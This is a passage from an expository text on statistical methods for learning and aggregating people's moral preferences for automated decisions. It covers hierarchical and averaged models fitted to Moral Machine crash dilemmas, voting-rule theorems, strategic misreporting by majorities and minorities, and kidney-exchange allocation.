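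$$F(\Theta) = A\Theta$$

The researchers wrote this matrix themselves, although they suggest that a later model could learn it from data. Using 18 features requires fewer weights than 24 separate entries would. It also means that an answer about a female doctor provides evidence about other women and other doctors. But the model can no longer represent a respondent who values female doctors more or less than their separate features would imply.

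Each respondent has a weight $w_d$ for each feature, and the value of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

$$u(\Theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{18} w_d\, F_d(\Theta)$$

Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles" and the sum a "utility". The utility replaces the log score in the Bradley-Terry model, and the same logistic curve converts the difference in utility between the two options into the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve.

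Suppose a respondent has weights of +1 for a human, −0.5 for being old, +0.2 for being female, +0.6 for being a doctor and −0.4 for crossing on red, and zero for everything else. Swerving would save one female doctor, and staying would save two old men crossing on red. The doctor is worth 1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. Each old man is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so together they are worth 0.2. The difference of 1.6 gives an 83 percent chance of swerving. If there were no traffic signal, the old men would be worth 1.0 together and the chance of swerving would fall to 69 percent.

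Each additional person of a given type adds the same amount to a group's value. Without a signal, one doctor is worth more than three old men (1.8 against 1.5) but less than four (2.0). Unlike the kidney survey, the Moral Machine includes groups of different sizes, but it provides limited evidence about such exchange rates. In five of the six contrasts, both groups have the same number of members. In the sixth, one group is a copy of the other with extra characters added. Only the random scenario can put one doctor against several old men, so at most one answer in 13 can show how a respondent trades numbers against personal features.

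### What the group adds

Thirteen answers cannot determine 18 weights. The hierarchical part of the model makes up for this by assuming that the weights of person $i$ in group $g$ come from a normal distribution:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The average $w^g$ is the group norm, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how members vary around it. Its diagonal contains the variance of each feature's weight, which is large where members disagree. The off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of weights vary together. A respondent who gives babies a high weight probably gives pregnant women a high weight too, so answers about babies can shift the estimate for pregnant women before that respondent has judged a scenario that includes a pregnant woman.

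The analyst estimates everything at once with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid w)\; P(w \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\; P(\Sigma^g)$$

A set of values is plausible if the personal weights predict the answers well and look like draws from the group's distribution. The last two terms are priors, which express what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. The prior for the group norm is a normal distribution centred on zero, so the starting assumption is that no feature counts for or against anyone. Kim and colleagues give the covariance matrix a standard prior, called LKJ, with a setting that mildly favours weak correlations.

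As an illustration, the researchers fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. The model has to estimate 1,782 personal weights, 18 averages, and 171 variances and covariances, so there are more unknowns than answers. The priors and the assumption of a common group supply the extra information needed for the estimates. The fit produced a Danish norm and a pattern of correlations. The weights of three Danes whom the researchers picked as examples varied noticeably. The illustration did not test whether the estimates were correct.

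### A theory of how children learn

The idea comes from developmental psychology. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) set out to explain how children acquire general moral attitudes from a few ambiguous examples of adult behaviour. They propose that a child interprets an adult's choices as trade-offs between people's welfare. How much the adult cares about somebody depends on the weights the adult gives to six relationships: self, kin, the adult's own group, all people, direct reciprocity (such as friendship) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider cooperative community). A child who sees an adult favour a brother can therefore predict how that adult will treat a cousin. The child also assumes that members of a group have similar weights.

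Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated society of 20 agents. The learner mostly observed its own relatives and group, and it quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about those of outsiders. The researchers call their choice of distributions provisional. For simplicity, they ignored correlations between weights, which Kim and colleagues later added to the model. The weights in the simulation are positive and sum to one, whereas those in the Moral Machine model can be negative.

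The later Moral Machine model includes the theory's inference about what other people value, but not its account of which values a learner should then adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two motives for changing one's own weights, because knowing what others value doesn't settle what the learner should value. Learners move towards the values of people they care about, and they also revise their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. For example, someone who grows fond of one foreigner may come to give all foreigners more weight. The researchers note that copying alone tends to average a society's values over the generations and cannot explain where new moral ideas come from.

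### Predicting five answers from eight

For the main test, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What receives a weight | Whose weights | Information shared between people |
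|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled characters | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everybody | All answers pooled |
| Pooled features | 18 features | One set for everybody | All answers pooled |
| Separate individuals | 18 features | One set per person | None |
| Hierarchical | 18 features | One set per person | Through the group's distribution |

The model that fits each person separately learns nothing about one person from another, so its accuracy stayed level as the samples grew, while the other three models improved. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the two pooled models to abstraction. They attribute the hierarchical model's lead over the pooled features model to personal weights, and its lead over the separate individuals model to what it learns from the group. They plot the accuracies without giving the figures, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. The smallest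 samples are also a weak test, because four people supply only 20 answers to predict and each answer changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

The hierarchical model differs from the model of separate individuals in having both a group norm and correlations between features, so comparing the two models doesn't show which difference is responsible for the improvement. The researchers also treated each sample as one group, although they drew its members from across the website's users. The result therefore supports borrowing information from other respondents in general, but it gives no evidence that a country is the right group to borrow from.

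Awad and colleagues found that the average preferences of 130 countries fell into three clusters that broadly follow geography and culture. The preference for saving the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Where respondents live therefore provides some information about their preferences, but country averages reveal little about how much individuals within each country differ.

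Kim and colleagues also tested the model against response times. They fitted it to 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States and measured its certainty about each judgement by how far the predicted chance of swerving was from 50 percent. Among responses that took no more than two minutes, people tended to answer faster when the model was more certain. The model had not used the response times, so this is independent evidence that a larger difference in utility corresponds to an easier choice.

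Kim and colleagues infer that slow respondents were close to indifferent. But people might also take longer because the picture contains more characters, or because both outcomes seem terrible. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), treats response times as one of three aids to fast moral learning, along with abstraction and the link between individuals and society. *Heirarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma* builds response times into the model, which assumes that people accumulate evidence for each option until they have enough to decide. It successfully predicted both the choices and the response times in 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents.

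### How the group can reverse one person's answers

Statisticians call the pull towards the group average shrinkage. Take the weight for youth, and suppose the group norm is +1 with a variance of 0.25 between members. One respondent's own answers suggest a weight of −1, which means that this person tends to save the older party. But there are few answers, so this estimate has a variance of 1. If both sources of information follow normal distributions, each one counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance. The group norm counts 1/0.25 = 4 and the respondent's own answers count 1:

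$$\hat{w} = \frac{4 \times (+1) + 1 \times (-1)}{4 + 1} = +0.6$$

The model's estimate has the opposite sign from the respondent's answers. If two people differ only in that one is young, the answers alone suggest a 27 percent chance that this respondent would save the young one, while the model predicts a 65 percent chance.

This is a sensible prediction if the assumptions are correct. Only about 2 percent of such a group have a negative weight for youth, so a few answers in favour of the old are more likely to be slips, or reactions to something else in the picture, than to reflect a rare conviction. Among members whose answers suggest a weight of −1, about 91 percent have a true weight that is positive. Across the whole group, shrinkage reduces the average squared error of the estimates from 1 to 0.2. It makes estimates less accurate, on average, only for the 1 to 2 percent of members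 whose true weight is more than about 1.2 from the group norm.

For those people, the estimate can be much worse. If the respondent's true weight is −1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.6. More answers would help, but just bringing the estimate to zero would take about four times as much evidence. A Moral Machine session has only two scenarios designed to test age, and a respondent's first eight answers might include neither.

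A person's answers also count for more when the rest of the group disagree more with each other. If the variance between members were 4 instead of 0.25, the same answers would give an estimate of −0.6. The model therefore pulls a dissenter's estimate less toward the group average in a diverse country than in a uniform one.

The assumption of a normal distribution causes a different problem when a group contains a distinct minority. Suppose nine people in ten have a weight of +1.2 for youth and one in ten has a weight of −0.8. The average is still +1, and the variance is 0.36. A model that fits a normal distribution to this group will estimate the minority's weights at about +0.5 on average, if their own answers are as uncertain as before. The minority would then appear to hold a milder version of the majority's view, and the estimates would not reveal the split. This modestly reduces accuracy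 in a system that only predicts answers, but in a system that decides who is saved, it removes the minority's position before anyone has weighed it against the majority's.

Sivill questions the assumption that people cluster tightly around a group norm and tests alternatives on different data. In a German driving simulator, 201 people each faced 24 test scenarios in which they steered a virtual car towards one of two lanes. The obstacles were male figures of different ages, and some scenarios put the driver's own life at risk. A version of Kim and colleagues' model predicted 82 percent of held-out choices. Its predictions improved when Sivill made the narrow prior on variation between people much wider, which lets personal weights lie further from the norm. They also improved with a weaker prior on correlations. The original priors had apparently pulled the estimates for different people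 closer together than the data justified, at least for these participants.

Sivill also tried centring each person's distribution halfway between the group norm and that person's answers to a questionnaire about general principles. Accuracy reached 85.5 percent, the highest in the study, though it varied considerably across parts of the data. In the example above, if the respondent's stated principles corresponded to a weight of −1, the centre would move from +1 to 0 and the estimate from +0.6 to −0.2. The Moral Machine could support something similar, because people can use sliders to state their priorities in its optional survey.

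### What a weighted sum misses

Personal weights don't help if people aren't adding up features. Agrawal and colleagues looked for such cases in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about two groups of pedestrians. They fitted simple models alongside a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern but is hard to interpret. Where the network's prediction was very different from a simple model's, they looked for the pattern the simple model was missing. They compared the simple model with the network rather than with the raw answers because, in a dataset this large, the biggest discrepancies with the answers are often noise. For example, both the simple model and the network had predicted that most people would save the humans in the dilemma where nearly everyone saved the animals.

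| Model, with one set of weights for everybody | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Sum of character values only | 71.9% |
| Character values plus both penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, plus the survey's six contrasts | 76.0% |
| The same, plus further contrasts and combinations of conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer in each dilemma | 80.4% |

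The last row shows the best result possible for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. This figure is probably a little too high, because Agrawal and colleagues tested the majority answers on the same data they had used to calculate them. By this figure, about a fifth of all answers went against the majority in their own dilemma, and refining a common set of weights cannot predict those. This is the strongest argument in these data for modelling individuals.

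The gap between the additive model and the network is only about one percentage point, but the additive model's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma, where it can be badly wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, lists some of these dilemmas. In each row below, the car was heading for the person in the first column, who was crossing illegally. To save that person, the car had to swerve into someone who was crossing legally.

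| Person crossing illegally | Crossing legally | Respondents who saved the person in the first column | Additive model's prediction | Neural network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Male doctor | Dog | 69% | 31% | 71% |
| Old woman | Cat | 67% | 31% | 62% |
| Boy | Old man | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| Girl | Old woman | 66% | 36% | 68% |

In the first three rows, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally add up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. A car that followed the additive model would kill a pregnant woman to save a cat, although nearly four in five respondents would save the woman. Most people seem to apply a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the traffic light shows. Giving every human a higher value would correct these cases, but it would also make each extra person in a group count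 for more, which would distort predictions for dilemmas between groups of different sizes. Agrawal and colleagues instead added one term that applies only to choices between humans and animals, and another for choices between young and old.

The rule had an exception for criminals. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new experiment in which participants chose between saving a dog and saving one of four men: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. Participants saved the criminal 11 to 28 percent less often than the other men, depending on the comparison.

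Another experiment compared two dilemmas that a model summing character values treats as identical. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. The added adults have equal value, so they should cancel out. They generally did when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child was crossing illegally, people were mostly more willing to sacrifice the young side if an adult was with the child. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking traffic rules but hold adults responsible. Kim and colleagues' model counts each illegal crosser separately, so an extra adult would make a difference. However, the difference would be equally large when the old person's side was crossing illegally, and the original survey data showed no such effect.

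The last experiment concerned crossings without a signal. People treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but they treated a man or a large person almost as an illegal crosser. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that respondents may have resolved the ambiguity in favour of the person they already wanted to save. A model with enough interaction terms can predict this pattern.

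### From fitted weights to an action

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles (2019)* objects to a different step in the argument. Kim and colleagues' assumption that respondents maximise utility does not imply that a car which maximises the fitted utilities acts ethically by utilitarian standards. The fitted weights describe whatever moved people to choose as they did, including personal wishes and prejudices. These need not track anyone's welfare, as the treatment of large people at crossings without a signal illustrates. The paper therefore accepts the weights at best as rough indicators of utilitarian value.

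A public authority may also reject a weight that the survey has measured accurately. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this prohibition conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. They don't think policymakers must follow the public's preference, but they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Separate weights make it easy to see what such a rule would remove, since an engineer can set the weights for age to zero and leave the others unchanged.

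Even with an agreed list of permissible features, the model alone is not a rule for deciding what the car should do. For a single crash, the fit to the Danish sample gives 99 personal probabilities of swerving and one from the group norm. An engineer could follow the owner's weights or the norm of the country where the crash happens, average everyone's weights, or draw a set of weights at random from the range of views. Who dies in a crash can depend on which method the engineer uses. Kim and colleagues do not choose among these methods.

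## Averaging 1.3 million people's fitted weights into one rule

The simplest way to turn many people's weights into one decision rule is to average them. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents, who had made 18,254,285 pairwise judgements. They fitted and averaged the individual models in advance so that a car with failed brakes would need only one set of weights, because it can't run over a million separate models in the split second it has to act.

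### One model per person, then the mean

The researchers describe each option by 23 features: whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, 20 counts (one for each type of character), and the total number of characters. The total is the sum of the 20 counts, so including it doesn't let a weighted sum express anything new.

Each respondent gets their own weights, $\beta$. The utility of an option $x$ varies at random around the weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$, following a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2. The difference between two utilities then has a variance of 1, and the probability that the respondent chooses $x$ over $z$ is

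$$P(x > z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a difference of 0 into 50 percent, 1 into 84 percent and 2 into 98 percent. Statisticians call this a probit model. As before, the best-fitting weights are those that make the person's answers most probable.

The summary is the mean of all the fitted weights:

$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

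In a crash, the car calculates $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each available option and carries out the one with the highest result.

Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a summary that reproduces the mix of rankings in the population, but they found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they matched utilities instead. For any option, they averaged all respondents' random utilities and proved that the mean weights give the single model closest to that average, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

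The proof is correct, but the average utility contains no information about disagreement. Suppose everybody in one population has a weight of +0.4 for youth, while in another population 70 percent of people have a weight of +1 and 30 percent have a weight of −1. The average utility has the same distribution in both populations.

### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The dataset has about 14 judgements per person, and with so few answers, some set of weights usually predicts all of them correctly. Scaling those weights up always makes the same answers more probable, so no finite set of weights fits best. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a plain maximum-likelihood fit, with no penalty on large weights. For many respondents, the size of the fitted weights therefore probably depends on when the software stopped searching. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate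 models and suggest the shared distribution of Kim and colleagues as a remedy, which would also keep the weights finite.

Their simulations give an idea of how many answers would be enough. They created 20 artificial voters with known weights for 10 features, generated answers from those weights and fitted the model to them. They then held a Borda count over five options, once with the true weights and once with the fitted ones. The two votes had the same winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 percent with 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 percent. Moral Machine respondents gave fewer than 15 answers each, and the model fitted to their answers has more than 20 features.

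### What the 98 percent measures

The researchers couldn't repeat this test on the real data, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma, so they tested only the averaging. They repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a ranking of the options from that respondent's fitted model, then held a Borda count over these rankings. They checked whether the winner was also the option with the highest utility under the mean weights. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options, falling gradually to 95.1 percent with ten.

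Averaging rarely changes the outcome of a vote among the fitted models. The mean weights reverse that vote in about one in 55 two-option dilemmas. This result doesn't show how often the averaged rule agrees with people's actual votes, because the rule and the models' vote are both computed from the same fitted weights. If those weights misrepresent the respondents, both will be wrong in the same way and still match closely.

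In a separate simulation with known weights and five options, the summary picked the same winner as a vote 93.9 percent of the time once there were enough voters. Noothigattu and colleagues call the small loss surprising. But they drew all the artificial voters' weights from one normal distribution around a common mean, so the simulation didn't include opposing camps, the case where an average is least representative.

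### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

Different voting rules often produce different winners, so anyone who automates a vote has to defend the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their summary makes this unnecessary for rules that count all voters equally and are both monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if a winner never becomes a loser because some voters moved it up their rankings. It is neutral if two options that swap places in every ranking also swap places in the result. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and plurality, in which the option with the most first places wins. The option with the highest summary utility wins or ties for first place under all of these rules.

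To apply a voting rule to the summary, the researchers treat its random utilities as a crowd. Each draw of utilities gives one ranking, and the probability of a ranking stands for the share of society that holds it. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the average utilities of options $a$ and $b$, with $\mu_a$ at least as high as $\mu_b$. Take any two utility values, with $u_1$ higher than $u_2$. Compare how likely it is that $a$ has the higher value and $b$ the lower with how likely the reverse is. For normal distributions with a variance of 1/2, the ratio is

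$$\frac{P(U_a = u_1,\ U_b = u_2)}{P(U_a = u_2,\ U_b = u_1)} = e^{\,2(u_1 - u_2)(\mu_a - \mu_b)} \ \ge\ 1$$

(Here $P$ is a probability density.) Every ranking with $a$ above $b$ is therefore at least as common in the crowd as the same ranking with $a$ and $b$ swapped.

Now suppose that some monotonic and neutral rule made $b$ a winner and $a$ a loser. Wherever a ranking with $a$ above $b$ is more common than its twin (the same ranking with $a$ and $b$ swapped), we can switch the surplus voters to the twin. This only moves $b$ up and $a$ down, so by monotonicity $b$ must still win and $a$ must still lose. But the new set of rankings is the old one with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so by neutrality $a$ must now win. This contradiction shows that no such rule exists.

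The mean weights also rank the remaining options the same way when one is removed, because each option's utility depends only on its own features. A Borda count can change its winner when a losing option is removed, as in the earlier example where patient B beats patient A only if the survey includes C.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the theorem to more voting rules and to utilities with other distributions, such as the Poisson and gamma. Their proofs use two looser criteria for calling one option better than another. The first is that a majority prefers it, and the second is that at least as many voters place it first, at least as many place it in their top two, and so on down the ranking. For the distributions they study, both criteria identify the same best option. Fioravanti and colleagues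 suggest that a designer could justify an automated decision by citing the good properties of all the rules that agree on it.

### The disagreement that averaging removes

This justification is weaker than it looks, because real populations can divide in ways that the summary's crowd cannot. In the same example, suppose 60 people rank the patients A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Patient A has the most first places and would beat either of the others in a direct vote. But B wins the Borda count, so someone has to decide which kind of winner to choose.

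No single summary model can produce these rankings, because the theorem would then require all the rules to accept the same winner. The crowd in the theorem consists of noisy copies of one average person. When the researchers fit a model to an individual, they interpret the spread of its rankings as uncertainty about that person's preferences. After averaging, they interpret the same spread as disagreement within society, although they fixed its size in advance, regardless of how much people actually disagree. The voting rules agree because averaging has already removed the disagreements that would lead to different winners.

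In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a paper with two of the same authors, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) similarly write that the summary step may significantly reduce accuracy, and that the voting rule makes no difference because of the summary's structure. In their own work on food donations, they let the individual models vote.

Averaging weights can overturn a majority. Suppose a car must choose which of two groups to spare, the groups differ only in one feature, and three respondents have weights of +1, +1 and −5 for that feature. Two of the three favour the group that has it, but the mean weight is −1, so the car sacrifices that group. In a vote among the three fitted models, the group would win with 56 percent, because the first two models each choose it 84 percent of the time and the third almost never does. The summary model chooses it only 16 percent of the time.

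The fitted weights do not measure how much people care, so we cannot infer from them that the third person cares five times as much as each of the others. If that person really did, perhaps their view should prevail.

### Strength of view and consistency of answering

The fitted weight for a feature depends on how strongly a person feels about it and how consistently that person answers. In a logistic model, choices alone determine the utilities only up to their scale, as Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*. Researchers usually fix the amount of randomness and attribute everything else to the weights. The probit model has the same limitation, and Noothigattu and colleagues follow the same convention by giving every respondent's utilities a variance of 1/2.

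Two respondents might both value saving a doctor 1 unit more than saving someone else, but make random errors of different sizes when they compare two options. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 units for the first respondent and 2 for the second, the first chooses the doctor 98 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. Each fitted weight estimates the person's true weight divided by the standard deviation of their errors, so with enough answers the fitted weights would be 2 and 0.5. The first respondent therefore has four times as much influence on the mean, even though the two have identical values.

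Giving the second respondent less influence may be reasonable if they were clicking carelessly. But people also answer inconsistently when they find a choice hard, and the answers of someone who follows a definite rule will seem inconsistent under the model if a weighted sum can't represent that rule. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hurried or poorly informed users to cancel out across the population. However, inconsistent answers also pull a person's weights towards zero, and averaging doesn't correct this.

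Hess describes another convention, in which the analyst fixes the weight of one attribute and estimates the randomness instead. In the Moral Machine, this could mean dividing all of a person's weights by the weight they give to saving one more life. Two people with the same values would then have the same influence, however consistently they answered. The method fails for people whose answers show almost no preference for saving more lives, because dividing by a weight close to zero gives enormous numbers.

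### A majority and a minority

Even if every person has the same total influence, averaging can give a minority less than its share. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a population split into a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and both groups' weight vectors have the same magnitude. The differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. These simplifications are meant to isolate the effect of averaging.

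Under these assumptions, a set of weights is an arrow of length 1, and only its direction affects choices. The two groups disagree about a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The mean arrow lies somewhere between the two, and its position determines who wins the contested cases:

$$\text{minority's share} = \frac{\text{angle between the mean and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

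Suppose 70 percent of people care only about saving the younger group, and 30 percent care only about saving the group that is obeying the traffic signal. Their arrows are at right angles, and the mean weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for legality. The two sides disagree when the younger group is breaking the law, and the minority then gets its way only if the difference in legality is more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the difference in youth. The mean arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority prevails in about 26 percent (23.2/90) of contested cases, less than its 30 percent share of the population.

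The minority does worse when it disagrees more deeply with the majority. Suppose its members also prefer to save the old, with weights of −0.87 for youth and 0.5 for legality. Their arrow is now 150 degrees from the majority's. The mean weights are 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.44 for youth and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for legality, which puts the mean arrow only 18.8 degrees from the majority's. The minority's share falls to 18.8/150, or about 12.5 percent. The minority mainly cancels part of the majority's weight for youth, which shortens the mean arrow but hardly turns it.

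| Angle between the groups | Cases they disagree about | Contested cases won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

Whether these shares are unfair depends on what they are compared with. Feffer and colleagues compare them with the minority's share of the population. In the same model, a majority vote on each case would give the minority nothing, so averaging gives the minority more as long as everyone answers truthfully. The shares also depend on the mix of cases. Many Moral Machine scenarios isolate one attribute, such as age. If 70 percent of people have a weight of +1 for youth and 30 percent have −1, the mean is +0.4, and the car always saves the young when only age differs.

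### Answering strategically

Respondents who know how the average works can gain by misstating their views. In the right-angle example, the majority doesn't care about traffic signals, but it can pretend to prefer people who ignore them. If its members report a weight of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for legality, the mean weight for legality is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero. The car then considers only youth, and the majority wins every contested case. The minority can't get a better result by misstating its own views.

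Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also look for equilibria, in which neither group could do better by changing its report while the other group's stays the same. In any equilibrium where each group settles on a single report, the majority prevails in 100 percent of cases. No such equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed. For a 30 percent minority, this happens at angles of about 155 degrees or more.

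A minority gains much less from lying. If the majority is truthful, a 30 percent minority can turn the mean at most 25.4 degrees away from the majority's direction. That would raise the minority's share from 26 to 28 percent when the two groups are at right angles, and from 12.5 to 17 percent when they are 150 degrees apart.

In this analysis, the groups state their weights directly and know each other's size and views. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate, because each would do best by giving the same answers as under a common plan. But a Moral Machine visitor can only click through a few dilemmas and has a tiny effect on a mean over 1.3 million people. The website was built to study how people judge such cases, so visitors had little reason to answer strategically. Organised groups would have a reason if a regulator announced that a survey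 would be used to program real cars. The original method, unlike the analysis, puts no limit on the length of anyone's weights, so group members could also increase their influence by answering with exaggerated consistency.

Fioravanti and colleagues leave open whether some way of combining fitted models could prevent people from gaining by lying or by answering more than once.

### Medians, lotteries and discussion

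Feffer and colleagues consider several replacements for the mean. One takes the median of each weight separately. For weights of +1, +1 and −5, the median is +1, which matches the majority's view. Earlier work had shown that nobody can gain by lying alone under this method, though a group acting together can. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every case where the groups disagree, even when everyone is truthful. Another replacement is the geometric median, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's. It treats all the weights together, but in general people can still gain by lying.

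A lottery called randomised dictatorship solves both problems in their model. The system picks one person at random and applies that person's weights. Lying can only hurt the liar, because anyone's answers might decide for everybody, and a 30 percent minority gets its way in 30 percent of contested cases on average. The economists who first studied such lotteries found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn. Many people would also object to letting a stranger's opinions decide a matter of life and death.

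Feffer and colleagues don't think a better formula would be enough. They recommend that the people affected also discuss their differences, and cite research suggesting that voting works better when combined with deliberation.

### What the averaged rule chose

Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers behind the averaged rule, described some of its choices in an interview for The Outline's *What would the average human do?* The system would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who isn't a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone who has a home. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, commented that crowdsourcing makes an AI system ethical or unethical in the same way as large numbers of people are. Procaccia told The Outline that the system was a proof of concept and wasn't ready for deployment.

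Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and they note that the scenarios leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They think the most important extension is to add ethical or legal principles over time. For example, a ban on considering social status would prevent the choice against the homeless person.

They also suggest summarising the population with a small number of models instead of one. Opposing camps could then keep separate weights, and the summary might match the individual models more closely. But the theorem would no longer apply, so the designers would again have to choose and defend a voting rule.

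## Kidney exchange with weights drawn from the range of views

A system can keep a population's whole range of views and draw from it whenever it needs a set of weights, rather than reducing the population to one model or a few. Freedman's workshop paper *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) does this with the answers of the 289 participants in the kidney survey. It criticises an earlier rule by Freedman and four co-authors, which always saves a patient with profile 1 over one with profile 2, although some participants chose profile 2.

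### Fitting a distribution to the answers

Freedman uses the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model, which economists use to estimate demand for competing products such as cars, with the public as consumers and patients as products. Each patient profile $x$ has three yes-or-no attributes: being 30, drinking rarely and having no other illness. Each person's weights on these attributes, $\beta$, come from a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Fitting the model requires estimating nine numbers: three averages, three variances and three covariances.

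Let $c_k(i,j)$ be the profile that respondent $k$ chose from the pair $i$ and $j$. The likelihood of that respondent's 28 answers is

$$L_k(\mu, \Sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \Sigma)} \left[ \prod_{i,j} \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_{c_k(i,j)}}}{e^{\beta \cdot x_i} + e^{\beta \cdot x_j}} \right]$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of one answer. The product over all 28 pairs comes before the average over possible weights, so a single set of weights has to account for all of a respondent's answers. Fitting the model means finding the $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that maximise the average of $\log L_k$ over all respondents.

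Because of this order, the model can distinguish a divided public from an undecided one, which pooled rates can't do. Four of the 28 pairs differ only in age. Suppose the average weight for youth is zero, so that respondents split evenly on each of the four. If everyone's weight is zero, about 6 percent of respondents will choose the young patient all four times. If weights instead vary between people with a standard deviation of 2, about 23 percent will.

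The distribution has the same form as in the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues, but Freedman uses no priors, computes one best estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ instead of a range of plausible values, and never estimates any individual's weights. Priors are much less necessary here than in the Danish example, because Freedman fits nine numbers to 8,092 answers, while the Danish example had more unknowns than answers. Priors can also distort the results. In *Estimating the mixed logit model by maximum simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes*, Akinc and Vandebroek (2017) tested several priors for the covariance matrix in simulations and found that the default settings in many software packages can give very unreliable results.

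Both methods assume that weights follow a single bell curve, and this matters more when a system draws weights from the curve. In the earlier example, nine people in ten had a weight of +1.2 for youth and one in ten had −0.8. A normal distribution with the same average and variance falls below zero only about 5 percent of the time. Draws would therefore favour the old about half as often as people do, and most draws would be weights that nobody holds. Freedman doesn't report the fitted averages and covariances, so readers can't check how often a draw favours the old or the sick.

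### One draw for each donor

When a patient-donor pair $u$ enters the pool, the system draws a set of weights $\beta_u$ and uses it to score every patient $v$ who could receive that donor's kidney:

$$w(u,v) = \beta_u \cdot x_v + \varepsilon_{uv}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{uv}$ is a random error. The draw stands for a view picked at random from the public, and the donor's opinion plays no part. The system then rescales each draw's scores to run from 0 to 1. Without this step, a draw with large weights could dominate the total, just as a very consistent respondent can dominate an average.

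The first program stays the same. The second keeps its constraints, including the one that holds the number of transplants at its maximum, but now adds up the drawn scores:

$$\max \sum_{c} \Big[ \sum_{(u,v) \in c} w(u,v) \Big] x_c$$

Under the single ranking, a patient has the same score whoever the donor is. When weights are drawn from the range of views, the score also depends on the donor. This has an odd effect in the example with three pairs, where the pair with the type A patient can swap with either of two pairs with type B patients. One type B patient is 70 with no other health problems, and the other is a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. Only the draw attached to the type A pair compares these two patients. Suppose it favours the 70-year-old, with a score of 0.6 against 0.4 for the 30-year-old.

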